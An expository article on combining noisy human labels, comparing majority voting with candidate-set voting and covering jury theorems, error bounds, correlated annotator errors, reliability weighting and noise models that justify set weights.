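# Voting on noisy human labels: single labels, candidate sets and the number of annotators

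## Labels, annotators and two ways of voting

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples paired with answers, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it or a chatbot's reply with a score for helpfulness. The answer is the label, and the thing it describes is the item. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels, then test it on labelled items it has not seen. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) note in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that a wrong label can pass into the model as an error and can also make a benchmark misleading.

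An annotator is a person who assigns labels to items. Some annotators do small paid tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and others are professionals working in their own field. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than four million US dollars a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) came from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A labelling platform paid them between 28 and 90 dollars an hour, depending on their country and education.

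Annotators give feedback in three main forms. A class label places an item in one of several categories, such as true, false or unverifiable for a claim. A rating is a score on a scale, for example for how helpful or coherent an answer is. A preference is a choice between two answers from a model to the same question. In each case the annotator picks from a finite list, called the label set, whose size is $r$. A bare preference has $r = 2$, a five-point rating has $r = 5$, and a task that asks for the breed of a dog may have $r$ above a hundred. Voting therefore works for all three forms, but it ignores the distance between ratings, treating 4 and 5 as no closer to each other than 1 and 5.

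### Why several people label one item

Chew and colleagues distinguish three reasons why annotators make mistakes. The item itself may be hard. In the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", for example, a reader cannot be sure whether the bird or the cage can talk. An annotator may also have a lasting weakness, such as a lack of medical knowledge that leads them to reject a true claim about vitamin D every time they see it. Finally, an annotator who knows the answer may slip because they are tired or distracted.

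Even one person's answers to the same question can vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The group was small, and a change of taste is not quite a mistake, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on one answer from one person.

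The usual remedy is to ask several people about the same item and hope that their errors cancel. The number of annotators per item, $l$, varies a great deal in practice. *HPSv3* (2025) trains a model to score images by human preference. For its training data, 9 to 19 people looked at each pair of images and chose the one they preferred. They first had to pass a test against the judgements of professional artists. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked ten people about each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas. Smaller groups are also common. Among the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), one has three to five annotators for each pair of answers, and another has a single annotator for most comparisons.

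Budgets limit the number of annotators, since each extra one costs about as much as the last. An extra annotator is also likely to mislabel any item that nearly everyone else gets wrong. For both reasons, there is interest in getting more information from each existing annotator.

### Full labels and candidate sets

A full label is a single label that the annotator must choose, however unsure they are. Full voting then selects the label that most annotators gave. Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez (2018), in *Candidate labeling for crowd learning*, write the rule as

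$$v(L) = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbb{1}(c_j = c)$$

Here $c_j$ is the label from annotator $j$, and $L$ is the collection of all $l$ answers. $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of annotators who answered $c$. The "arg max" is the label with the most votes, and a random draw breaks any tie for first place. The winner does not need a majority, although many authors call this majority voting. With five annotators, for example, a label with two votes beats three labels with one vote each.

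A candidate set, written $S$, contains all the labels that an annotator thinks could be correct. The annotator sees the same list as before but may tick more than one entry. Someone who is certain ticks one, and someone who can only rule out a few possibilities ticks all the rest. Candidate voting adds the sets up as follows:

$$\nu(L) = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{j=1}^{l} \frac{1}{|S_j|}\,\mathbb{1}(c \in S_j)$$

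$S_j$ is the set of labels that annotator $j$ named, and $|S_j|$ is the number of labels in it. Each annotator has one vote and divides it equally among the labels in their set, so each label in a set of two gets half a vote. Ties are again broken at random.

If every annotator names exactly one label, then $|S_j| = 1$ for every $j$, the fraction equals 1, and "$c$ is in $S_j$" means the same as "$c_j = c$". The formula then reduces to the one for full voting. Candidate voting therefore generalises full voting, and the two can differ only when at least one annotator names more than one label. Splitting each vote equally is a design choice. The approval rule instead gives a whole vote to every label in a set, whatever the set's size.

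### Cheetah, leopard or jaguar

Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, show what a single forced answer can lose. Two workers look at a photograph of a spotted cat. One is sure that it is either a cheetah or a leopard. The other is unsure about a different feature of the picture and thinks that it is either a cheetah or a jaguar. If each may give only one answer, they may well choose "leopard" and "jaguar". Nobody has then voted for the one animal that both considered possible. If they may name both of their candidates, the totals change:

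| What the workers give | Cheetah | Leopard | Jaguar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full labels: leopard; jaguar | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate sets: {cheetah, leopard}; {cheetah, jaguar} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The full labels here are the unlucky case. Suppose the animal is a cheetah and each worker, when forced to choose one label, tosses a fair coin between their two candidates. With probability 1/4 both say "cheetah", and full voting is right. With probability 1/2 exactly one does, and the random tie-break is right half the time. With probability 1/4 neither does, and full voting is wrong. Full voting is therefore right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, while candidate voting is always right. Doubling the group to two workers of each kind raises the probability for full voting only to 5/8.

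The example favors candidate sets in one respect, because the two workers have different doubts. If both hesitated between cheetah and leopard, each label would score 1 and the random draw would decide, so candidate voting would be right half the time, as often as full voting. Candidate voting does better when each worker can rule out a label that the other cannot.

Letting annotators name more than one label also gains little when there are only two labels. An annotator who names both adds half a vote to each, so the lead doesn't change. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to $r > 2$. Half-votes can still matter when the goal is to measure the share of support as well as find the winner. Taubenfeld and colleagues let their annotators answer "neutral" when neither of two actions seemed better, and counted each neutral answer as half a vote for both. If six people choose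 one action, two choose the other and two are neutral, support for the leading action is 70%; leaving out the neutral answers would make it 75%. Only 7% of the answers in their study were neutral, and its main conclusions stayed the same without them.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a single answer can't express everything a person knows is older than machine learning. Shah and colleagues trace it to the psychology of examinations. In 1953 Coombs observed that people taking multiple-choice tests often feel confident about eliminating some of the wrong alternatives and then guess among the rest. He suggested that they cross out every alternative they considered wrong, which leaves a candidate set.

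Political scientists have studied a similar ballot. *Approval Voting* (Brams and Fishburn, 1978) analyses elections in which voters can give one whole vote to each of as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Its example is the 1970 race for a United States Senate seat in New York, which the conservative, Buckley, won with 39% of the vote because two more liberal candidates divided the rest, Ottinger taking 37% and Goodell 24%. The paper cites one estimate that Goodell would have won under approval voting with about 59%, against about 55% for each of the others. Robert Weber, in an essay also called *Approval Voting*, recalls that this election helped prompt him to propose the method as a graduate student. The equal split has also been used in elections. Voters in Peoria, Illinois, have chosen some of their city council that way since 1991, with up to five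 names on a ballot.

Goodell's position resembles the cheetah's, since both are widely acceptable options that lose when each voter can choose only one. But an annotator is trying to report a fact rather than express a preference. Brams and Fishburn proved that, among systems with one ballot and no ranking, approval voting gives people the least reason to misstate their preferences, but a ballot that encourages honest preferences won't necessarily identify the correct label. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues set the approval-voting literature aside for this reason.

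Machine learning research added the missing assumption that exactly one answer in the set is correct, though it isn't known which. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, studied photographs whose captions list the people present but don't match names to faces, so each face has several possible names. They used the screenplays of the television series *Lost* similarly, and their method named the characters with an error of 6% when choosing among eight names. The method worked because the characters appear in different combinations. If two names always occur together, no method can use the sets alone to determine which is which, the same problem as in the cheetah-and-leopard tie.

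In that work the sets came from captions and scripts, usually one set for each face, and the theory assumed that the right name was in the set. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues applied the idea to crowdsourcing. They proposed asking several annotators for a set each and combining the sets by the formula above. Each set would probably, but not certainly, contain the true label. They tested the proposal on simulated annotators. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) later collected real sets for a standard image collection in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*. For each picture, they had ten Mechanical Turk workers tick as many of ten categories as they wished. The workers returned 502,190 sets containing 712,109 labels, about 1.4 labels per set.

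### One true label

Both voting rules are meant to recover the true label of an item, written $c^*$, which is its one correct label. A vote is in error when any other label wins, and the error rate is the probability of that happening. Shah and colleagues assume that exactly one option is correct for each question, and Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues assume the same for each item. A candidate set therefore expresses doubt, so a worker who ticks both "cheetah" and "leopard" is unsure which one the animal is. This differs from what Cour and colleagues call multi-label learning, where a photograph can correctly have the labels "beach", "boat" and "palm tree" all at once.

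The assumption of a single correct label $c^*$ suits a photograph of one animal much better than it suits preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* instructed participants to judge by their own opinion and not by any outside standard, so two people could choose opposite answers without either being mistaken. Chew and colleagues allow for such cases in a second version of their model, where the truth may differ between annotators. A vote on such answers identifies the more popular one, but there is no $c^*$ against which to judge it wrong.

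## How fast full voting improves as annotators are added

The simplest case has two labels and equally skilled annotators, each of whom is right with probability $p$. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often the majority of such a group would be right. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) states his jury theorem with two premises. The voters must be independent, meaning that whether one is right has no bearing on the chance that another is, and $p$ must be above one half. If both premises hold, the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and it approaches 1.

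When each annotator is right with probability $p = 0.7$, three annotators are all right with probability 0.343, and exactly two of them are right with probability 0.441, so the vote is right with probability 0.784. This probability rises to 0.837 with five annotators and 0.901 with nine. With two labels and random tie-breaks, an even number of annotators does no better than the odd number just below it, so four do exactly as well as three.

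Adding two annotators to a group of three changes the result only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. If each annotator is right with probability $p = 0.7$, the newcomers turn a wrong majority into a right one with probability 0.093 and a right majority into a wrong one with probability 0.040, so the probability of a right majority rises by 0.053. Close splits become rarer in larger groups, so going from seven annotators to nine adds only 0.027.

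If $p$ is below one half, the harmful change is more likely, and the majority's accuracy falls toward zero as annotators are added. One annotator with $p = 0.4$ is right 40% of the time, but a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%. If $p$ is exactly one half, the vote is right half the time, however many annotators take part.

### Why the error falls exponentially

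A short counting argument gives the rate. Write down the annotators' results in order, for example right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least half of the entries are "wrong". When $p > 1/2$, no such sequence has a probability above $(p(1-p))^{l/2}$, which is the value for an even split. There are $2^l$ possible sequences in all, so

$$P(\text{error}) \le 2^l\,(p(1-p))^{l/2} = \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^l$$

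At $p = 0.7$ the quantity in the large brackets is 0.917, and every extra annotator multiplies the bound by that factor.

Many authors prefer a slightly weaker bound that is easier to read. *Odds Law* (2026) derives it from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of independent quantities strays from its expected value. A wrong majority means that the share of right answers, which should be near $p$, has fallen to one half or less. Hoeffding's inequality gives

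$$P(\text{error}) \le e^{-2l(p-1/2)^2}$$

Both bounds overestimate the error for small groups. At $p = 0.7$, Hoeffding's bound guarantees an error below 1% only with at least 58 annotators, although 31 are enough.

Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, use a version of the bound for annotators of unequal skill, which replaces $p$ with the group's average accuracy and doubles the right-hand side. They also find that the number of labels each item needs for the vote to be right on every item in a dataset grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. With an average accuracy of 0.7, their bound gives about 47 annotators for a 95% chance of getting a single item right. For a 95% chance of getting 10,000 items all right, it gives about 160 per item, which few projects could pay for.

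An upper bound leaves open whether the true error falls faster. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, settled the question for large groups. They showed that the error of majority voting behaves like $e^{-lJ}$, while the error of the best possible rule, which knows how accurate each annotator is, behaves like $e^{-lI}$. If annotator $i$ has accuracy $p_i$, the two exponents are

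$$J = -\min_{0<t\le 1} \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log\left[p_i t + \frac{1-p_i}{t}\right], \qquad I = -\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log\left(2\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}\right)$$

When all annotators are equally accurate, $J$ and $I$ are equal, and both match the rate from the counting argument. In that case, no other rule beats a plain majority vote. At $p = 0.7$ both are 0.087, so in the long run each tenfold cut in the error takes about 26 more annotators.

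When accuracies differ, $J$ is smaller than $I$. For example, if half the annotators have an accuracy of 0.9 and half 0.6, $J$ is about 0.168 and $I$ is about 0.266. Cutting the error probability tenfold then takes about 14 more annotators under majority voting and about 9 under the best rule.

### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, an annotator can be wrong more often than right and still help. Whether voting finds the true label depends on the difficulty distribution $d(c)$, the chance that a random annotator's single answer to an item is $c$. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the jury theorem to this case. It proves that if voters are independent and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the probability that the correct option wins outright approaches 1 as voters are added. The true label therefore only needs to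 be the most likely answer, even if its probability is well below one half.

Consider an item with $d = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, where the first number belongs to the true label:

| Annotators | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of full voting | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

With full labels, adding a second annotator does not improve the result, whatever the numbers or the label set. If the two annotators agree, their shared answer wins. If they disagree, the random draw picks one of their two answers. In both cases, the result is the answer of one annotator chosen at random. Two candidate sets can do better, as in the cheetah example.

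With three annotators, two correct answers can outvote a mistaken one. Two or more of the three name the true label with probability 0.50. All three answers differ with probability $6 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, and the random draw then picks the true label one time in three. The accuracy is therefore $0.50 + 0.18/3 = 0.56$.

The fourth annotator helps here, unlike in the two-label case, because their answer settles these three-way ties. That answer is right half the time, compared with a third of the time for a random draw, so accuracy rises by $0.18 \times (1/2 - 1/3) = 0.03$. In all other cases the fourth annotator's gains and losses cancel.

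Larger groups are harder to analyse than with two labels, since a vote for one label is a vote that the others did not get, and the totals therefore depend on each other. The usual way round this is to compare the true label with one wrong label at a time. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the true label's probability and that of the most likely wrong label. The chance that a given wrong label catches up is at most $e^{-l\Delta^2/2}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, and there are $r - 1$ wrong labels, so

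$$P(\text{error}) \le (r-1)\,e^{-l\Delta^2/2}$$

Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, proved bounds of this kind for human annotators. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give the bound in the form above and a sharper one whose exponent is $-\log\left(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\right)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the true label and its closest rival. They study self-consistency, which means asking a language model the same question many times and keeping the most common answer, but the same mathematics applies to any independent votes.

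The number of annotators needed grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$. After $l$ votes, the true label leads its closest rival by $l\Delta$ votes on average, while the random variation in that lead grows only like $\sqrt{l}$. The lead becomes dependable once $l\Delta$ is well above $\sqrt{l}$, or equivalently once $l$ is well above $1/\Delta^2$. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that this rate cannot be improved in general. With fewer than $1/\Delta^2$ votes, the probability that the vote fails stays above a fixed level in some cases, however small the gap $\Delta$ is.

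List and Goodin's calculations show that a narrower gap requires many more voters. For $d = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, with a gap of 0.2, the true label wins outright with probability 0.937 among 51 voters. For $d = (0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$, the gap is a quarter as large, so a similar result should take about 16 times as many voters, or 816. They calculate a probability of 0.918 for 601 voters and 0.965 for 1,001.

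If the gap is negative, so that some wrong label is the most common answer, more votes make the result worse, as with two labels and $p$ below one half. *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu, 2023) showed that the error tends to zero only under certain conditions on these probabilities and otherwise grows with the number of voters. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting did harm on 57% of 198 hard science questions for one family of small language models and on 66% for another.

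### Two effects of a larger label set

A longer list of labels can make voting more or less accurate. It helps if annotators are right as often as before and their errors spread over more labels, because each wrong label then gets fewer votes. At the extreme, *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer given only 20% of the time still wins if all the other answers differ from one another.

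List and Goodin's table gives the probability that the true label, listed first, wins outright. Ties count as failures, so random tie-breaking would give slightly higher probabilities.

| Difficulty distribution | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.664 | 0.937 | 0.987 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.708 | 0.939 | 0.987 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 |
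| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 |

Individual accuracy is nearly the same in the first two rows, but the errors fall on one label in the first row and on two in the second. With 51 voters, this raises the vote's accuracy from 0.557 to 0.937. The third row splits the rarest label in two and leaves the main rival at 0.3. This helps slightly with 11 voters and makes no visible difference with 101, because in a large group the closest rival is the only wrong label with a real chance of winning. In the last two rows, the extra label takes votes from the main rival, so the benefit persists in large groups.

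New labels have the opposite effect when they split the votes for the true one. Suppose a photograph shows a husky and the choice is between "dog" and "wolf". If 90% of annotators answer "dog", a vote among three of them is right with probability 0.972. Now replace "dog" with "husky" and "malamute", another sled dog, and suppose the answers become 50% husky, 40% malamute and 10% wolf. The gap between the two most common answers shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1, and a vote among three annotators is right with probability 0.54. The drop is partly due to the second question asking for a more specific label.

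The annotators' accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict how accurate their vote will be. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes this point about self-consistency, where two sets of answers with identical records of right and wrong can lead to different voting results, depending on whether the wrong answers match each other. A pilot study for choosing $l$ should keep the answers as well as the scores.

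### When annotators make the same mistakes

All the rates above assume independence, which is the harder premise to defend. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that votes which do not influence each other may still have common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or distracting conditions. Ten people who label the same blurred photograph under the same instructions, for example, may tend to make the same mistakes. Adding annotators does not cancel these shared errors.

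*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) assumes that jurors' votes depend on the truth only through the evidence they share. Even a very large jury can then be wrong, because that evidence may be misleading.

Suppose annotators have an accuracy of 0.85 on four fifths of the items and 0.1 on the rest, which contain some misleading feature. Their average accuracy is 0.7, the same as in Condorcet's case above. Their votes are independent within each item, but across the whole dataset they tend to be wrong on the same items. A majority vote of three annotators is right on 75.7% of items and a vote of nine on 79.6%, compared with 78.4% and 90.1% when every item is equally hard. Adding more annotators can't raise accuracy above 80%, because the majority is nearly always wrong on the misleading items.

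Statisticians often summarise shared error by the correlation $\rho$ between the mistakes of two annotators, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation of what a given $\rho$ costs. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One vote has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair of different votes has covariance $\rho p(1-p)$. The average of $l$ votes combines $l$ variances and $l(l-1)$ covariances, so its variance is

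$$\frac{l\,p(1-p) + l(l-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)}{l^2} = p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(l-1)\rho}{l}$$

For independent votes the variance would be $p(1-p)/l$. The correlated votes are therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective number of votes:

$$l_{\text{eff}} = \frac{l}{1+(l-1)\rho}$$

Even a weak correlation between annotators' errors greatly reduces the benefit of adding votes. At $\rho = 0.1$, ten votes are equivalent to about 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to about 9.2, and no number of votes can exceed the equivalent of $1/\rho = 10$. Halving the correlation would raise that limit to 20, so recruiting annotators with different backgrounds can be better than recruiting more of the same kind. Panels of AI judges, whose errors are easier to measure in bulk, show far higher correlations. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges with a mean error correlation of 0.36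 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about two.

The correlation has to be between the annotators' errors. Two excellent annotators give nearly identical answers because both are usually right, so correlating their raw answers would make them look redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by computing the correlation separately for each true state.

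The formula also describes the average of the votes, not the majority vote, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) limits it to averaged errors. The effective number of votes is therefore useful as a warning about redundancy, but it predicts the majority's error rate poorly. In the example with misleading items, $\rho$ is about 0.43, so the effective number never exceeds 2.3. Yet the majority approaches an accuracy of 80%, which is between the accuracies of three and five independent annotators with $p = 0.7$.

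### Unequal skill and reliability weights

Condorcet also assumed that every voter is equally competent. If they aren't, a larger group can do worse than a smaller one. For example, if two annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 join one with an accuracy of 0.9, the majority is right with probability only 0.792, even though both new annotators are better than a coin toss. This is a loss only if the project knew which annotator was the good one and could have used that annotator alone. If it draws annotators at random from a mixed pool for every item, each vote's probability of being right is the pool's average accuracy, and adding more annotators helps as before.

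The usual response is to weight the votes. With two labels and known accuracies, the best rule gives annotator $i$ the weight $\log(p_i/(1-p_i))$. An annotator with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 and one with accuracy 0.6 gets 0.41, so the better annotator outvotes five of the weaker ones but not six. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the opposite label. Gao and colleagues note that such a person is as useful to the best rule as one who is right 90% of the time.

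In practice nobody knows the accuracies, since finding them would require the true labels. Dawid and Skene proposed a way round this in 1979, which estimates the labels and the annotators' reliability together. It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true label and one column for each label the annotator might give. The entry in row $g$ and column $h$ is the probability that this annotator answers $h$ when the truth is $g$. Gao and colleagues write the method as two alternating steps, which need a starting point:

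1. Take a first guess at every item's label, for example by full voting.
2. Treat the current guesses as true and fill in each annotator's matrix. If an annotator labelled 50 items that currently count as cats and called 10 of them dogs, the entry for "cat, answered dog" is 0.2. Items with uncertain labels count fractionally.
3. Use the matrices to judge each item again. For every possible true label, multiply together the probabilities that the annotators would have given the answers they gave, then rescale the products so that they sum to 1.
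4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle, and give each item its most probable label.

For step 3, suppose the annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 answers "dog" and the two with an accuracy of 0.6 answer "cat". If the item is a dog, these answers have probability $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If it is a cat, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. After rescaling the two values to sum to 1, "dog" has a probability of 0.8, while full voting would choose "cat".

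Besides an annotator's overall accuracy, the matrix can record which classes they confuse. If someone recognises huskies reliably but calls most malamutes huskies, the method gives their "malamute" more weight than their "husky". Gao and colleagues proved that if the estimated matrices are accurate enough, the resulting labels reach the best exponent $I$. With a good starting estimate, one round is enough.

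Estimating the matrices accurately takes a lot of data. Each has $r(r-1)$ free entries, or 90 for ten labels, and many crowd workers label only a few items before they leave. Li and Yu describe a simpler version that uses only each annotator's accuracy and treats all wrong labels as equally likely. They also proposed an iterative form of weighted voting that did at least as well as the leading methods in their experiments and ran about a hundred times faster. Heinecke and Reyzin instead use majority voting on only a small set of items, test the annotators against the results, and send each remaining item to one of the best annotators for a single label. This suits tasks such as naming cat breeds, where a large crowd contains a few experts.

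All these methods estimate annotators' reliability from the votes themselves, so they share the weaknesses of voting. Aeeneh and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop. When majority voting is mostly right, the annotators who agree with it tend to be the good ones, and giving them more weight improves the labels further. When it is mostly wrong, the method gives more weight to annotators who made the common mistake, and its error can exceed that of a plain vote. Shared error has a similar effect on a smaller scale. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that annotators err independently given the true label, so when several annotators make the same mistakes, it treats their frequent agreement as a sign of skill.

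## How much weight a candidate set should carry

Suppose three annotators label one item and return the sets $\{a\}$, $\{b,c,d\}$ and $\{b,e,f\}$. Under the approval rule, $b$ wins with two votes, while every other label has one. Under candidate voting, $a$ wins with one vote, because $b$ gets only a third of a vote from each of two annotators. The choice of rule therefore determines whether one annotator's certainty about $a$ counts for more than the agreement of two less certain annotators that $b$ is possible.

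Both rules belong to a family in which a set of $k$ labels adds a weight $w_k$ to each label in the set. *Size approval voting* (Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz, 2009) introduced this family for elections, with weights that are never negative and never rise with the size of the set. The approval rule has $w_k = 1$ for every size, and candidate voting has $w_k = 1/k$. Many weightings lie in between, such as $1/\sqrt{k}$, which elects $b$ in the example with 1.15 votes. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (Nathan, 2023) gives an election with three options in which each of these three weightings produces a different winner.

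Candidate voting reduces to full voting when every set has one label under both $1/k$ and the approval rule, so this property is no reason to prefer $1/k$ over approval. *Axiomatic Analysis of Approval-Based Scoring Rules* (Bardal and Endriss, 2025) offers a better argument. Among rules that weight a set only by its size, $1/k$ is the only choice that meets two conditions. The first, faithfulness, requires that if only one person votes, exactly the options they ticked win. The second, splitting, requires that if $k$ voters each name a different single option, the result stays the same when they all tick all $k$ of those options instead. The single votes give each option $w_1$ and the sets give each option $k\,w_k$, so the two agree only if $w_k = w_1/k$.

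Splitting is a reasonable condition for sharing influence equally between voters, but it is harder to defend for labelling. If three annotators answer $b$, $c$ and $d$ separately, at least two of them are wrong, whereas all three may be right if each ticks $\{b,c,d\}$. The sets are therefore better evidence that the true label is one of those three, even though $1/k$ weighting gives the same totals in both cases. Choosing a weight for its accuracy requires a model of how annotators decide which labels to tick.

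### Sets as noisy signals of the true label

Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, treat each set as a noisy signal of one true label. A noise model gives the probability of every possible set for each possible true label. The best rule is then the one that maximises likelihood, which means choosing the label that would make the collected sets most probable. In their basic model the annotators answer independently, and a set is less probable the further it lies from the truth:

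$$P(S \mid c^* = c) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\varphi^{\,d(c,S)}, \qquad 0 < \varphi < 1$$

Here $d(c,S)$ is the distance between $S$ and $\{c\}$, the set that a perfectly informed annotator would give. The parameter $\varphi$ sets the amount of noise. When it is near zero, almost everyone answers $\{c\}$. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the model treats all labels alike, $Z$ is the same for every $c$ and does not affect the comparison between labels.

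Multiplying the probabilities of all the sets gives $\varphi$ raised to the sum of the distances. Because $\varphi$ is below 1, the most likely label is the one with the smallest total distance to the sets. For a set of $k$ labels the distance has only two possible values, $d_{\text{in}}(k)$ if the set contains $c$ and $d_{\text{out}}(k)$ if it does not. If no set contained $c$, its total would be the sum of the $d_{\text{out}}$ values, which is the same for every label. Each set that does contain $c$ lowers this total by $d_{\text{out}} - d_{\text{in}}$. Minimising the distance is therefore the same as holding a weighted vote with

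$$w_k = d_{\text{out}}(k) - d_{\text{in}}(k)$$

The Jaccard distance between two sets is 1 minus the ratio of the size of their overlap to the size of their union. If $S$ has $k$ labels and contains $c$, its overlap with $\{c\}$ has one label and their union has $k$, so $d_{\text{in}} = 1 - 1/k$. If $S$ does not contain $c$, the overlap is empty and $d_{\text{out}} = 1$. The difference $d_{\text{out}} - d_{\text{in}}$ is $1/k$. Allouche and colleagues thus used a noise model to derive the same candidate voting that Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues had proposed in 2018 without one.

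The Hamming distance counts the labels that are in one set but not in the other. It is $k-1$ if $S$ contains $c$ and $k+1$ if it does not. The difference is 2 for every size, and a constant weight is the approval rule. In the opening example the two distances favour different labels:

| | $\{a\}$ | $\{b,c,d\}$ | $\{b,e,f\}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard distance from $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
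| Jaccard distance from $b$ | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 1/3 |
| Hamming distance from $a$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Hamming distance from $b$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Under Hamming noise, each annotator decides on each label separately, ticking the true one with probability $p$ and leaving out each wrong one with the same probability. *Evaluating approval-based multiwinner voting in terms of robustness to noise* (2020) proves that the approval rule maximises likelihood under this model whenever $p$ is above one half, even in elections with several winners.

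Nathan shows that the two probabilities need not match. Let $t$ be the chance that an annotator ticks the true label and $f$ the chance that they tick any particular wrong one. Now compare a label inside the set with a label outside it. The annotator's set is more probable if the inside label is the true one, by the factor

$$\frac{t\,(1-f)}{(1-t)\,f}$$

The size of the set has cancelled out. Under this model, a longer set means that the annotator wrongly included more labels, which is unrelated to whether they recognised the true one. So if all annotators share the same $t$ and $f$, with $t$ above $f$, every set should carry the same weight however many labels it contains.

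The Jaccard model has no comparable story. Nathan shows how to construct a noise model for a whole range of weights between $1/k$ and 1, but finds a natural interpretation only for the approval rule. That a model exists for $1/k$ is therefore a weak argument for using it. What matters is whether annotators behave as the model predicts, and the two models differ in how often they expect a set to contain the true label. With six labels, and with the noise chosen so that single-label sets are right 76% of the time under both models, the predictions are:

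| Labels in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming noise (approval rule) | 76% | 89% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Jaccard noise (candidate voting) | 76% | 67% | 72% | 80% | 90% |
| Labels drawn at random | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |

Under Jaccard noise, sets of two contain the correct label less often than single labels do, and sets of five contain it only slightly more often than chance. Candidate voting therefore suits annotators who tick several labels because they know little about the item, while the approval rule suits those who could often have named the correct label but add others out of caution.

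### Inferring precision from the size of a set

In both models so far, all annotators are equally reliable. Allouche and colleagues also consider a version of Hamming noise in which each annotator has their own precision $p$. The factor above then becomes $(p/(1-p))^2$, so the best weight is proportional to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the same reliability weight as in a vote between two labels.

Nobody knows $p$, and if an annotator has labelled only one item there is no record from which to estimate it. Allouche and colleagues use the size of the set itself. The annotator ticks the true label with probability $p$ and each of the $r-1$ wrong ones with probability $1-p$, so the average size is

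$$E|S| = p + (r-1)(1-p) = (r-1) - (r-2)\,p$$

Putting the observed size in place of the average and solving for $p$ gives the estimate

$$\hat p = \frac{r-1-|S|}{r-2}$$

With six labels, the resulting weights fall much faster than those of candidate voting:

| Labels in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated precision $\hat p$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
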